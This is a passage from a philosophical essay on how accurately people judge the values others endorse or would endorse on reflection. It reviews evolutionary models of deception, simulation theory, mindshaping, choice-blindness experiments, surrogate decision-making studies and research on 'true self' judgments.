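Here g is the most a player could gain by secretly doing something else, k_n is the cost of sophistication level n, and q(n, 1) is the probability that a player at level n deceives someone at the lowest level. The cost of deception divided by its probability of success, k_n/q(n, 1), must therefore be at least g.

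Suppose two hunting partners get 3 units each if both share and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Cheating a partner who shares therefore gains 1 unit. Suppose also that the most efficient deceivers give up 0.6 units to maintain their skill. If they succeed half the time, c (0.6 divided by the success rate) is 1.2 and sharing is stable. If they succeed three times in four, c falls to 0.8. A deceiver then gains 0.75 units on average, which is more than the 0.6 given up, and the population has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin suspect that it would cycle endlessly between periods when almost everyone is simple and cooperative, and periods when players of different skill levels coexist and often cooperate badly.

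So displays of cooperative values can remain trustworthy if they are hard enough to fake. Everett and colleagues suggest that the risk of looking like a hypocrite might make some of them hard to fake. Someone who announces that lying is always wrong runs that risk with a single lie, so the announcement is riskier for people who sometimes lie than for people who never do.

Heller and Mohlin also find that sharing is no longer stable in games like this one if players who are not deceived fail, even very rarely, to see each other's preferences. This holds however much deception reduces the deceiver's fitness. Real people never see one another's motives perfectly, so the result is a problem for the partner-choice route. It may not rule that route out, because players in the model meet at random and cannot choose their partners. Heller and Mohlin note that altruism can evolve even when preferences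 are invisible if similar people meet more often than they would by chance, and choosing partners could bring similar people together. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, criticize models of this kind for usually assuming that players always settle into an equilibrium given their preferences.

The preferences in Heller and Mohlin's model are also the ones that players act on, so even a player who isn't deceived learns only what will motivate the other player. In real life, the person who displays a value most convincingly may sincerely endorse it and still give in to a strong enough temptation. An observer who trusted such a person would be right about the endorsed value but lose the meat anyway. Selection would then favor people who discount sincere convictions that don't control behavior.

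### Values under conditions that nobody met

Each of these routes depends on somebody eventually acting, such as by keeping a truce, thanking a friend or sharing food in a famine. Together they give good reason to expect some calibration to others' lasting commitments, and weaker reason to expect calibration to what others stand by after ordinary reflection. Long relationships provide the best evidence about both, because people who live together for years see one another tempted, sorry and calm.

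Persuasion comes closest to requiring people to predict idealized values, because persuaders have to foresee how others will change their minds. But Tomas would change his mind many times before becoming fully informed. If an observer has a 90 percent chance of predicting each change correctly, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of predicting ten changes in a row is about 35 percent.

An ability that evolved for the first few steps might still work for similar later steps, such as when Tomas corrects one more false belief about who killed whom. It is much less likely to work for steps that require him to imagine every life he could lead and decide whether honor is ever worth a death.

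## Other sources of accuracy: shared psychology, learning and social shaping

Tomas's aunt may know that he is sick of raiding, even if knowing such things never helped her ancestors leave more descendants. Perhaps she is sick of it too and assumes that he is like her. She may have learned from her mother how to spot reluctance, or heard him complain. Or perhaps he became gentle because she often told him he was when he was a boy. Each of these explanations would count against premise 4 of the argument, that nothing besides selection calibrated people's attributions of endorsed values.

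### Using oneself as a model

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that people's internal goals, the goals they think they have on reflection, and their expectations of how people with such goals behave all evolved together. He thinks reusing a person's own goals and sense of rationality to predict others was easier to evolve than a separate system.

Simulation theory holds that people use their own minds as models of other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised 2025) describes Alvin Goldman's three-stage version. The aunt first picks something to predict, such as whether Tomas will join tomorrow's raid. She then imagines having his beliefs and desires and reasons from them about what to do, without acting on the result. Finally, she attributes the result to him. She needs concepts such as belief and desire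 only at this last stage.

This tells her what Tomas will probably do. To find out what he endorses, she also has to imagine a later moment, such as a calm morning a week afterward, and ask herself whether she would be glad to have gone. If reflection works the same way in both of them, her answer is evidence of what his would be. This could be true even if reading endorsed values never gave anyone a selective advantage.

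Armstrong does not go this far. He conjectures that there is a shared origin, without genetic or experimental evidence, and uses it to explain why empathy helps people predict one another. He writes that this success is "a fact about you (and me), not about the world." But if the conjecture is right, the human prior has some support that premise 4 does not account for.

Projecting one's own view onto others is most accurate when nearly everyone would agree on reflection, which is also when observers need it least. Suppose 90 percent of a large band would disapprove of the raids on reflection. If members assume that everyone shares their own view, they will be right 82 percent of the time on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). They would be right 90 percent of the time if they assumed that everyone disapproves. Those who approve of the raids do worst, because projection makes them wrong about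 nine people in ten. If opinion is evenly divided, projection is no better than chance, unless people mostly judge relatives and friends who resemble them.

Misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people may show what happens when an observer's own mind is a poor model of someone else's. Psychologists long blamed these misunderstandings on a deficit in autistic people's theory of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Milton proposed in 2012 that they run in both directions, which he called the double empathy problem. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, also observes that non-autistic people have as much trouble understanding autistic people as autistic people have understanding them. She argues that autistic people are hard for others to understand to the extent that they do not develop the ability to think and act by the norms of everyday psychology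 that others share. Her explanation does not depend on simulation, so the case does not specifically favor simulation theory. But both her explanation and the simulation-based one imply that someone who is good at understanding similar people may have trouble understanding people who are different.

Shared psychology helps less with identifying idealized values. The aunt has never been fully informed either, so she has no fully informed opinion of her own to project onto Tomas.

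### Checking an attribution

The direct Milvian bridge covers everyday beliefs that helped our ancestors survive, but calculus and knowledge of quantum particles played no part in their survival. Wilkins and Griffiths therefore defend science by an indirect bridge. If we can trust our everyday faculties, we can use them to examine the data and arguments that scientists offer for their conclusions and methods. We can also use these faculties to "debug themselves", as people did when they discovered perceptual illusions and common errors in intuitive reasoning. For example, a stick standing in water looks bent, but we can run a hand along it and feel that it is straight.

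Wilkins and Griffiths do not extend this defense to religion. Jong and Visala replied that if scrutiny by ordinary faculties is enough, describing how religious or moral beliefs evolved cannot by itself rule out an indirect bridge for them. As Launonen and Visala explain, this reply makes the justification of religious beliefs depend on the evidence people have, without showing that any such belief is justified.

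The same is true of beliefs about what others value. An observer can ask Tomas about the raids when he is sober, compare what he tells his wife with what he tells his cousins, and notice whether he takes an easy chance to stay away. None of this is conclusive, since he may be flattering his wife or staying home because of a bad leg. But these sources tend to mislead in different ways, so an observer has more reason for confidence when they agree.

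These checks have a weakness that a scientist's don't, because an observer has to interpret everything Tomas says and does, whereas measuring the stick with a ruler requires no theory of mind. An observer who always mistakes Tomas's embarrassment for anger will bring that error to every conversation. These checks also couldn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair of wants and planner.

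On Watson's account, what Tomas values is roughly what he would put forward in a calm and honest moment, so an observer who has a frank talk with him on a calm day comes close to observing his values directly. The observer can't get as close to his idealized values through conversation.

The indirect bridge therefore supports the opinion of someone who has made these checks, but it supports their initial hunch only if the checks show that such hunches are usually right.

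### Learning to read minds

People may also learn much of their theory of mind from others. In *The cultural evolution of mind reading*, Heyes and Frith compare it to reading print. Both skills derive meaning from signs, depend on dedicated areas of the brain, vary between cultures around a universal core, and can be impaired by heritable disorders. Heyes and Frith propose that infants are born with mechanisms that give them accurate expectations about behavior, but that explicit mind reading, like literacy, passes from one generation to the next through verbal instruction.

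Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, compares theory of mind to literacy. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved genes for reading. Yet literate adults have specialized brain mechanisms for reading, so teaching must have produced them. Heyes thinks theory of mind develops similarly. Genes make children friendly, attentive to faces and voices, and good at learning in general. Children then learn to interpret minds from their parents and other adults, and later from talking with their peers and reading fiction. On this view, a way of thinking can spread because the people who have it teach more students, not just because they have more children.

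If Heyes is right, the ability to identify accurately the values others would endorse could have spread without affecting how many children anyone had. People would only have needed to notice which elders understood others unusually well and learn from them.

Strickland and Jacob reject the comparison with literacy in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*. They say it rests partly on the claim that mind reading varies between cultures as much as reading words does. *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that theory of mind varies too much between cultures and produces too many mistakes to be simply an evolved response to social life, but varies less than a purely cultural explanation predicts.

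The evidence from infants is also mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which children as young as 13 months seemed to understand that someone had a false belief. But in a 2025 study by many laboratories, 703 adults took account of what a character knew when looking ahead to where the character would go, while 521 toddlers did not. The toddlers did use goals to anticipate actions. This fits the idea that children start with expectations about goals and behavior and learn much of the rest, though it doesn't show that they learn it through instruction.

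None of these experiments tested whether children can distinguish what a person wants from what the person approves of wanting. Acquiring that skill very likely takes a good deal of learning.

### What corrects a mistake

The comparison with print has an important limit. A teacher can correct a child's misread word by looking at the page, but a father who tells his son that Tomas is fighting out of grief has only his own interpretation to go on, and may pass on his own mistake. The best corrections come from the person being interpreted, who can explain, complain or say thank you.

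Ada might learn this way whether Ben regrets his drinking. Suppose she starts with even odds that he does and hides the wine at three feasts. At each feast, there is a 60 percent chance that he will thank her if he regrets drinking and a 20 percent chance if he doesn't. Each thank-you is three times as likely if he has regrets, so if he thanks her all three times, the odds rise to 27 to 1, and she should be about 96 percent sure. But if Ben is so polite that he would thank her 60 percent of the time in either case, she can't learn from his thanks whether he has regrets. Hiding the wine more often would not help, because she would need a different kind of evidence.

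People also differ in how much they hear about one another's minds. *Folk Psychology as a Theory* mentions societies in the Pacific where people commonly say it is impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to know what others think or feel. It also cites a finding that mothers in the United Kingdom comment on their infants' mental states more often than mothers in India. *Pragmatics and Theory of Mind across cultures* treats language as a critical source of children's understanding of minds. Children who hear less talk about minds may get fewer corrections of the kind Ben can give Ada, though they could instead learn from what people do.

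### Which customs preserve accurate readings?

Whether learning across generations improves accuracy depends on why people keep some ideas and drop others. Taylor Davis points out that children in both India and the United States learn that the Earth goes around the Sun. Religious beliefs differ between the two countries, which Davis takes as a sign that they spread for reasons other than truth.

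Launonen and Visala reply that a field can track truth without the power to predict, since historians and evolutionary biologists mainly try to explain things. They place academic fields on a continuum of sensitivity to truth, with the natural sciences at the upper end and psychology and history in the middle. Ethics, philosophy and theology, where experts disagree most, are at the lower end. Launonen and Visala also discuss research on why people adopt beliefs without examining the evidence, for example because most people around them hold those beliefs or because someone prestigious does.

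Customs for interpreting people could survive whether or not they identify the values people would endorse. A band might keep a rule against relying on a drunk man's promise because bargains made with sober men last longer. It might also keep the saying "every real man wants revenge" because it makes young men willing to fight. That saying could spread even if most of the young men would reject revenge on reflection, especially if famous warriors repeated it.

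Agreement between unconnected societies would be some evidence that a custom is accurate. It would be weaker evidence than similar agreement in astronomy, because shared psychology can also lead people to the same mistakes, such as believing in weather gods.

Claims about what Tomas endorses probably fall near the psychology end of the continuum, since people can question him and watch what he does. Claims about his idealized values are closer to ethics, because people first have to decide which changes to him would count as improvements.

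### Making people fit what others say of them

An attribution can also become accurate by changing the person to match it, a process called mindshaping. The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki have argued, in separate work since 2007 and 2008, that this is the main function of everyday talk about minds. People shape one another through imitation, teaching and pressure to conform, which makes them easier to predict. *The Folk Psychological Spiral* notes that theorists of the evolutionary function of such talk have stressed explanation and regulation. If they are right, premise 2 is too narrow, because attributions could have affected fitness by changing behavior as well as by predicting it.

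McGeer compares this to chess. Beginners learn the rules and then practice, with plenty of correction, until their own thinking follows the game's rules and strategies. They can then understand what other players are trying to do in a way an outsider cannot. If an opponent moves a rook diagonally, a chess player objects rather than revising a theory of how the opponent thinks, and the two work out who has made a mistake. In everyday life, people similarly demand explanations and apologies when someone thinks or acts in a way that makes no sense to them.

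McGeer applies this to values. In her view, values are desires that people think they ought to have and try to live by. When Tomas says that he values peace, he is making up his mind as well as reporting something he has found inside himself, and others can hold him to it. His friends may remind him of this the next time his cousins call.

Mindshaping could make an attribution accurate even if it began as a guess. If the neighbor who flipped a coin had told Tomas throughout his childhood that he was a born avenger, and he had believed her, she would now be right. In practice, mindshaping can't replace mind reading altogether, because people who want to correct Tomas must first notice that he has strayed.

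### How easily people accept a view attributed to them

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when someone reverses their moral opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime.

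The questionnaire used a trick from stage magic. Some of the statements were on a paper slip lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed a new set of statements. The experimenter then asked them to read out and explain three of their ratings, two of which were now beside statements that meant the opposite of what they had rated. After each statement, the experimenter summed up the participant's apparent view in a question, such as whether they did agree that governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail.

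Participants noticed only 44 percent of the reversed principles and 50 percent of the reversed issues, even counting cases where they said only afterward that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversal. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice a switched choice.

Many participants also defended their new positions. Three raters, who did not know the original answers, judged transcripts of the explanations. All three agreed that 53 percent of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

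Indifference does not explain these results well. The undetected reversals moved participants' opinions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal if they had given a stronger rating, but they still missed 31 percent of reversals of the most extreme ratings. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. Politically active participants, however, noticed reversals more often when the statements concerned current issues than when they concerned general principles.

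Hall and colleagues suggest that people who accept a reversal may be showing a flexibility that is sometimes healthy, because a thoughtful person can see both sides of a hard question. They are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real attitude beforehand, since that would mean half the Swedish population had no articulated views on the most visible moral issues of the day.

It is less clear whether the new opinions last. Hall and colleagues could not test this because they explained the trick to everyone at the end. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which switched preferences between faces affected later choices and reversed political attitudes changed how people intended to vote. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants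 there were also less confident about reversed answers, even when they hadn't noticed the reversal, so some trace of their original opinions may have survived.

Wu found that people noticed switches even less often when they judged unfamiliar texts. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI responses and then explained their choices, but on 200 occasions the screen showed them the response they had rejected instead. They noticed only 9 percent of the switches. Some of their explanations still fitted the response they had chosen, which again suggests that a person can fail to object without having lost the original preference.

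These experiments make mindshaping more plausible, because they show that people can start defending an opinion within minutes of hearing that it is theirs. They also suggest that conversation is a less reliable check. If the elder asks, "So you want revenge?", Tomas may defend revenge eloquently, with arguments he would not have thought of otherwise. She would do better to ask him an open question, let him hear the case for both sides, and ask again a few weeks later. An endorsed value is one he would still defend after that, and a few minutes of questioning is not enough to tell whether he would.

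### Is a shaped value the person's own?

Suppose Tomas's band tells every girl that she values obedience, praises her when she obeys and mocks her when she doesn't. By age 20, his sister Mira sincerely says that obedience matters to her. The band now seems to be right about her, but one might object that she has only absorbed what others expected and would not endorse obedience if she thought about it freely. McGeer acknowledges that the norms people enforce on one another include many about gender and others that support unjust relations between races.

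The natural reply is that everyone's values are shaped by outside influences. A child who becomes kind because adults praised kindness can grow up to endorse it wholeheartedly. Where a value came from doesn't settle whether a person endorses it, just as Kekulé's dream didn't settle whether he was right about benzene. Mira endorses obedience if she would stand by it after thinking calmly about it, including about how she came to care about it. On McGeer's account, people can also argue about what the norms should be, as well as about who has broken them.

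This reply is convincing if Mira has seen women live differently and can disagree without being punished. If she hasn't, her upbringing may have shaped how she reflects as well as what she values, and she might defend obedience whenever she reflects calmly. People who say she values obedience would then be right by the standard of ordinary reflection, even if the process that shaped her was unfair. But Mira might still reject obedience if she were better informed, so mindshaping can make people accurate about endorsed values while leaving them wrong about idealized ones.

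Social pressure can also change what people do without changing what they endorse. If reading B is correct, the cousins have treated Tomas as an avenger for years, and he has joined 19 raids in 20 without coming to value revenge. Their expectations have then made his behavior easy to predict, but the cousins are still wrong about what he values.

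## How accurate people are about what others value

Because Tomas is hypothetical, we can stipulate that his cousins are wrong about him. Researchers who study real people have to find out what a person values before they can say whether anyone has judged it correctly, and they usually do this by asking the person. Asking works fairly well for values that people already hold and talk about, and less well for choices they have never had to make.

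### Values that people say they hold

In *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014) compared people's ratings of their own values with ratings by others who knew them well. The median correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.47 for four broad groups of values and 0.50 for six factors specific to the participants' culture. For the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness, it was 0.51. People therefore seem to judge the values of those they know well about as accurately as their personalities.

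Suppose a friend thinks that Tomas cares about tradition more than most people do. If friends' ratings and self-ratings correlate at 0.5 and both follow a bell curve, Tomas will also put himself in the upper half about two times in three, compared with one time in two if the friend knew nothing about him. Dobewall and colleagues also estimated how well the ratings would match if the questionnaires had no measurement error. The median correlations then rose above 0.65, which would make the friend right at least 72 percent of the time. The corrected correlations are a better estimate of what friends know, but any actual rating still contains measurement error.

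Dobewall and colleagues call this accuracy remarkable, and it is good evidence that friends aren't just guessing. But the correlation measures only whether friends put people in roughly the right order. A friend who overrated everyone's kindness by the same amount could still have a perfect correlation. Friends' ratings are also compared with people's ratings of themselves, which can be wrong. If Tomas likes to think of himself as merciful and often says so, he and his friend may agree that he values mercy even though he would never stand by it. The ratings are very general too, so a friend could know that Tomas cares about peace without knowing whether he would make an exception for his brother's killer.

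Conduct offers a partial check on what people say about themselves. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports a survey of well-acquainted pairs about two traits, honesty–humility and guilt proneness. Participants tended to assume that their partners were like them, but they judged their partners' moral character reasonably well even after the researchers allowed for both real and assumed similarity. People who scored low on these traits also reported or showed more delinquency, unethical decisions and misconduct at work, regardless of how the researchers collected the scores, so the ratings capture something that affects behavior. Guilt proneness is closer to endorsement than most traits are, since people often feel guilty about what they disapprove of. But guilt can outlast the belief behind it, as in Watson's example of divorce.

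When people judge strangers, they have much less information and rely more on how they see themselves. Thielmann, Rau and Locke, in *Trait-Specificity Versus Global Positivity*, asked 2,287 people in one study and 3,563 in another to rate ten strangers each. Participants who saw themselves as honest, for example, tended to see strangers as honest too. Much of this happened because some people think well of everybody. After correcting for that, the researchers found the tendency mainly for traits closely linked to values. In the first study, these traits were honesty–humility and openness to experience, and the effect was large enough to matter on only one of the two questionnaires participants used to describe themselves.

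Earlier research fits this pattern. Thielmann and colleagues combined previous results and found an average correlation of 0.42 between how people rated their own honesty–humility and how they rated other people's. The correlation was 0.29 for openness and no more than 0.12 for the other four traits in the same model. There is no consistent evidence that people project traits such as neuroticism, which are hard to see from outside, as they should if they were merely filling gaps in their knowledge. People thus seem especially likely to mistake their own outlook for someone else's when judging values, at least until they get to know the person.

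### Choices in situations a person has not faced

When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative to act as a surrogate and choose the treatment the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates' accuracy by giving them and patients the same hypothetical scenarios separately and comparing their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and almost 20,000 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's preference correctly 68 percent of the time. They were no more accurate if the patient had picked them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them.

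Newer work has not changed this picture much. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies that included scenarios about cognitive impairment, agreement between surrogates and patients ranged from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71 percent. Two small studies in that review suggest that talking may help. Surrogates were more accurate in one study of 50 pairs if they had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand, and in another of 60 pairs if they had listened to the patient discuss values with a member of the research team. Perhaps people learn more from hearing someone explain a view to an outsider than from talking with someone when both assume they already understand each other. But the combined result from the 16 studies deserves more weight than these two small samples.

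Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, examined how well 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over knew their partners' wishes about the end of life. Participants used a four-point scale to rate how important 11 things, such as choosing where to die or not being a burden, would be to their partner in the last six months of life. On average, they matched the partner's own rating exactly for 5.1 items and were right about whether the partner considered the item important at all for 8.6. They also predicted the partner's answers to three questions about medical treatment and got an average of 1.9 right.

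More than 80 percent of participants felt that they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. These participants were more accurate than the others, but their confidence was still higher than the results justified.

It is also hard to tell how much of this accuracy came from the partners knowing each other. On each of the three treatment questions, most people in the survey gave the same answer. If they were incapacitated with little hope of recovery, 94.6 percent would forgo treatment to prolong life. In their current health, 63.3 percent would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, and 59.1 percent would accept reduced awareness to escape unbearable symptoms. A stranger who always guessed the majority answer would get about 2.2 of the three questions right on average, more than the partners did. The comparison is a little unfair to the partners, because they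 could answer "don't know" and earn no point, and few people have read the survey results. Still, a surrogate can score well by knowing what most people want.

Surrogates may also know what the patient values and still predict the wrong choice. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes surrogates who believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. It suggests that some of their errors came from differences in attitudes to risk. For example, a husband may know that his wife dreads being kept alive by machines, but wrongly predict that she would accept a treatment with a 5 percent chance of success because he would take that gamble himself. If such cases are common, the 68 percent figure understates how well surrogates understand patients' values.

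One can also object that some patients have no settled preference to predict. A healthy person of 60 who has never thought about being in a coma may make up an answer and give a different one next month. Suppose one in five of a patient's answers to yes-or-no questions is effectively a coin toss. Even a perfect surrogate would then match only 90 percent of the answers, and a surrogate who matched 68 percent would be right about roughly 73 percent of the settled preferences. If two in five answers were coin tosses, the same surrogate would be right about 80 percent of the settled preferences.

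The objection has some merit, but it can't easily explain the whole shortfall. If surrogates who are right 68 percent of the time overall judged settled preferences perfectly, 64 percent of patients' answers would have to be coin tosses. Researchers could estimate the real proportion by asking patients the same questions several times. Patients who keep changing their minds may be partly creating their values by choosing, as Carlsmith suggests, in which case the surrogate has no settled preference to predict.

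Even when a patient's answer stays the same over time, it is still a prediction about how they would feel. Someone who says today that life in a wheelchair would be unbearable may feel differently after a year in one. Surrogate studies measure whether the surrogate's prediction matches the patient's. They don't test whether the patient would still give the same answer after living with the condition.

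### What people value deep down

Experimental philosophers avoid having to find out what a person endorses by inventing a character and telling participants what he endorses. In a 2009 study that Newman and colleagues describe, Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder did this with a man called Jim. In one version, Jim believes he should promote the interests of all races equally, but he sometimes feels a pull toward racial discrimination, acts on it, and wishes he could stop feeling it. In the other, Jim shares his culture's racist views and believes he should favor his own race, but he sometimes feels a pull toward racial equality, acts on it, and wishes he could stop feeling it.

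In both stories, Jim feels drawn toward something he rejects, so on Frankfurt's or Watson's account he does not value it. Participants tended to agree that he does not value discrimination in the first story, but they tended to say that he does value equality in the second.

Newman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 54 undergraduates and added questions, including one about Jim's true self, "the person he really is deep down". Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree).

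| Statement about the pull that Jim rejects | Pull toward equality | Pull toward discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jim actually values what it draws him toward | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him toward it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him toward it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him toward it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

The last two rows show that participants understood the stories. They recognized that the pull came from Jim's feelings and went against his beliefs, and they answered these questions almost identically for both versions. Their own moral views seem to have affected only their judgments of what Jim valued and who he really was. They agreed only mildly that he valued equality, though (the midpoint of the scale is 5).

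Newman and colleagues think that people assume everyone has a good true self, and count something as a person's value if the true self wants it. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference in answers between the two stories another judgment explains. Ratings of the true self accounted for part of the difference, while ratings of Jim's feelings and beliefs did not. However, participants said what Jim valued before they answered the question about his true self, so they could have decided that he valued equality and then described his true self to match.

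A further experiment with 570 adults tested the causal claim more directly by telling participants, before they read a story, that the character was good or evil deep down. This changed their judgments in the predicted direction when the researchers combined the results for values, happiness, weakness of will and blame. For values alone, the effect was only 0.10 standard deviations, compared with about 1.1 for the difference between the two Jim stories. Only some of the participants judged values, so an effect that small could easily be chance. The evidence that moral opinions influence what people think Jim values is therefore much better than the evidence that beliefs about a true self explain why.

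The other experiments suggest that observers will imagine hidden attitudes to make a person seem better. In one, 161 adults read about characters who felt good almost every day and were highly satisfied with their lives. One version of a character called Maria looks after her children and her friends. Another drops her old friends to chase celebrities, and nothing in the story suggests that she has secret regrets. On a seven-point scale, participants were more inclined to think that the characters who behaved badly felt very differently about their lives deep down (5.35, against 3.93 for those who behaved well). They also rated the badly behaved characters as less happy (5.21 against 6.25).

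In another experiment, participants read about characters who abandoned a decision. In one story, an assassin either decides to give up killing but then kills again for money, or decides to continue killing but then can't go through with it. Participants saw much more weakness of will in characters who did wrong (5.73 on a nine-point scale) than in those who did right (2.74).

Participants may not have been wrong about Jim. They knew what he believed, and perhaps they use the word "value" for something other than reflective approval. They may also have assumed that he would give up his racism if he thought about it more. That claim about his idealized values could well be true, since racist beliefs often depend on factual mistakes. The stories can't settle this because they don't include what Jim would think if he knew more. But participants' answers do suggest that people's judgments about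 what someone values depend partly on their own view of what is good.

### When observers disagree about what is good

This matters most when observers have different moral views. Newman and colleagues also summarize the third experiment in a 2014 paper by Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe. One group of participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for gay people but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. The other group read about a man who wanted to sleep with other men but concluded on reflection that this was wrong. Participants then said whether the man's belief was part of his true self.

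Liberals tended to count the belief that homosexuality was acceptable as part of a man's true self, but not the belief that it was wrong. Conservatives did the opposite. If people identified the true self with reflection, they would have counted both men's beliefs, and if they identified it with strong feelings, they would have counted neither. Everyone in a group had read the same story, so the disagreement came from the observers.

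Tomas's neighbors could disagree in the same way. Those who think the raids are wicked may see him as a peaceful man under pressure, while those who think they are honorable may see him as a born avenger. Both readings fit his record, so it gives neither side a reason to reconsider.

*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first two experiments from the same 2014 paper with 803 Americans. In the first experiment, participants read about people whose behavior had changed for better or worse, and judged whether the change reflected the person's true self. The stories described each person as different from the participant in almost every way. In the second experiment, the changes fitted either liberal or conservative values. The table gives each effect as the share of variation in the judgments it explains, after excluding variation due to other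 factors, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Effect on judgments of the true self | Original experiments | Lee and Feldman |
|---|---|---|
| Change for the better or worse, choosing between true self and surface self | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
| Change for the better or worse, rating scale | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.25) |
| Whether the change fits the observer's politics | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.41) |

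The general preference for good changes was still substantial, but smaller than in the original. Lee and Feldman had expected a smaller effect because the first experiment had only 130 participants and unusually large effects. The political effect grew from barely detectable to large. This may be partly because Lee and Feldman let people describe themselves as independents instead of making everyone choose liberal or conservative, so we shouldn't conclude that Americans have become more partisan about the true self.

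The political effect is more worrying for accuracy than the shared belief that people are good deep down. When liberals and conservatives each find their own values in the same person, at least one side must be wrong, assuming there is a fact of the matter. The shared belief might often be correct, and observers who held it would at least agree with one another.

Lee and Feldman did not repeat the experiment about homosexuality, because it involved religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing topic in the United States. Their results therefore cover people who change, but not how observers judge someone whose desires and reflective beliefs conflict. Participants in all these experiments also knew only a few sentences about an imaginary man and could not ask him anything, so they lacked the evidence that friends accumulate. Given how well friends' ratings agree with self-ratings,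 people probably rely on their own morality mainly when they lack other evidence, such as when judging what someone would endorse on a question that person has never discussed.

### Opinions that others will come to hold

Rogers et al. (2017), in *Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 254 Americans for their views on nine topics, from abortion to soft drinks, and how they expected public opinion to change. On every topic, people tended to expect opinion to move toward their own view. For example, 91 percent of those who wanted easier access to abortion expected opinion to move in that direction, compared with 47 percent of those who wanted access to be harder.

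People tend to expect others to move toward their views over time, in addition to overestimating how many already agree with them. In a second study, with 602 participants, supporters of President Trump estimated that 49 percent of people taking such surveys supported him and that 57 percent would do so a year later. His opponents estimated 37 percent and expected a fall to 29 percent. The gap between the two groups' estimates was therefore 12 points for the present and grew to 28 points for the future. The pattern persisted when participants could earn money for an accurate forecast.

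When asked whether support would be greater or less in a year, 83 percent of the 213 supporters and 23 percent of the 389 opponents said greater. About 56 percent of all participants were therefore wrong if support rose, and about 44 percent were wrong if it fell, both close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Rogers et al. suggest that people see their own views as objective and therefore expect others to discover the truth in time. To test this, they asked 277 smartphone users which operating system they preferred. Some then explained why a sensible person might share their preference, and the rest explained why a sensible person might prefer the other system. The first group came to see their preference as more objective, and 85 percent of them predicted that their system would be the more popular in five years, compared with 70 percent of the second group.

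This explanation is relevant to idealized values because an observer who expects people to agree with them after learning more will also expect a fully informed Tomas to agree. An observer whose view rests on good evidence has reason to expect others to accept it once they see that evidence. But people on both sides of a dispute expect this, and they can't tell which side is right from how objective they feel.

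The studies don't show how well anyone can predict a particular person's change of mind. Public opinion can shift as young people replace old ones, even if no one changes their mind. The tendency may also depend on where people live. In a survey of 824 people in four countries, it appeared in China, Japan and the United Kingdom, but the result for the Netherlands was not statistically significant.

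### A setting where people did not seem to project

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis looked for projection in much simpler choices and found no significant sign of it. Their 73 participants repeatedly chose between two ways of allocating payoffs to themselves and another player. In other rounds, they predicted another player's choice and then saw it. The researchers estimated participants' preferences from their own choices, and their initial expectations of others from their predictions.

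| Preference | Average estimated from choices | Average that participants expected in others | Correlation between a participant's own preference and the expected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on one's own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Weight on the other player's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

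The correlations in the last column were all close to zero. If participants had projected their own preferences, the correlations would have been clearly positive, because generous players would have expected more generosity from others than selfish players did.

However, the sample was too small to rule out modest projection. With 73 people, a measured correlation of 0.03 is compatible with true values from about −0.20 to 0.26. That range excludes a correlation as large as the 0.42 that Thielmann and colleagues report for honesty–humility, but not a weaker one. Errors in the estimates also push correlations toward zero. When Stanley and colleagues simulated players with known preferences, their method's estimates correlated 0.86 with the true values for the weight on the other player's payoff, but only 0.60 for the dislike of being ahead.

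Perhaps people project less when dividing small payoffs than when judging questions they think have a right answer, which would fit the smartphone experiment. But how much to care about a stranger is also a moral question, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The repeated games also gave participants regular feedback, which most people never get when they guess a stranger's politics.

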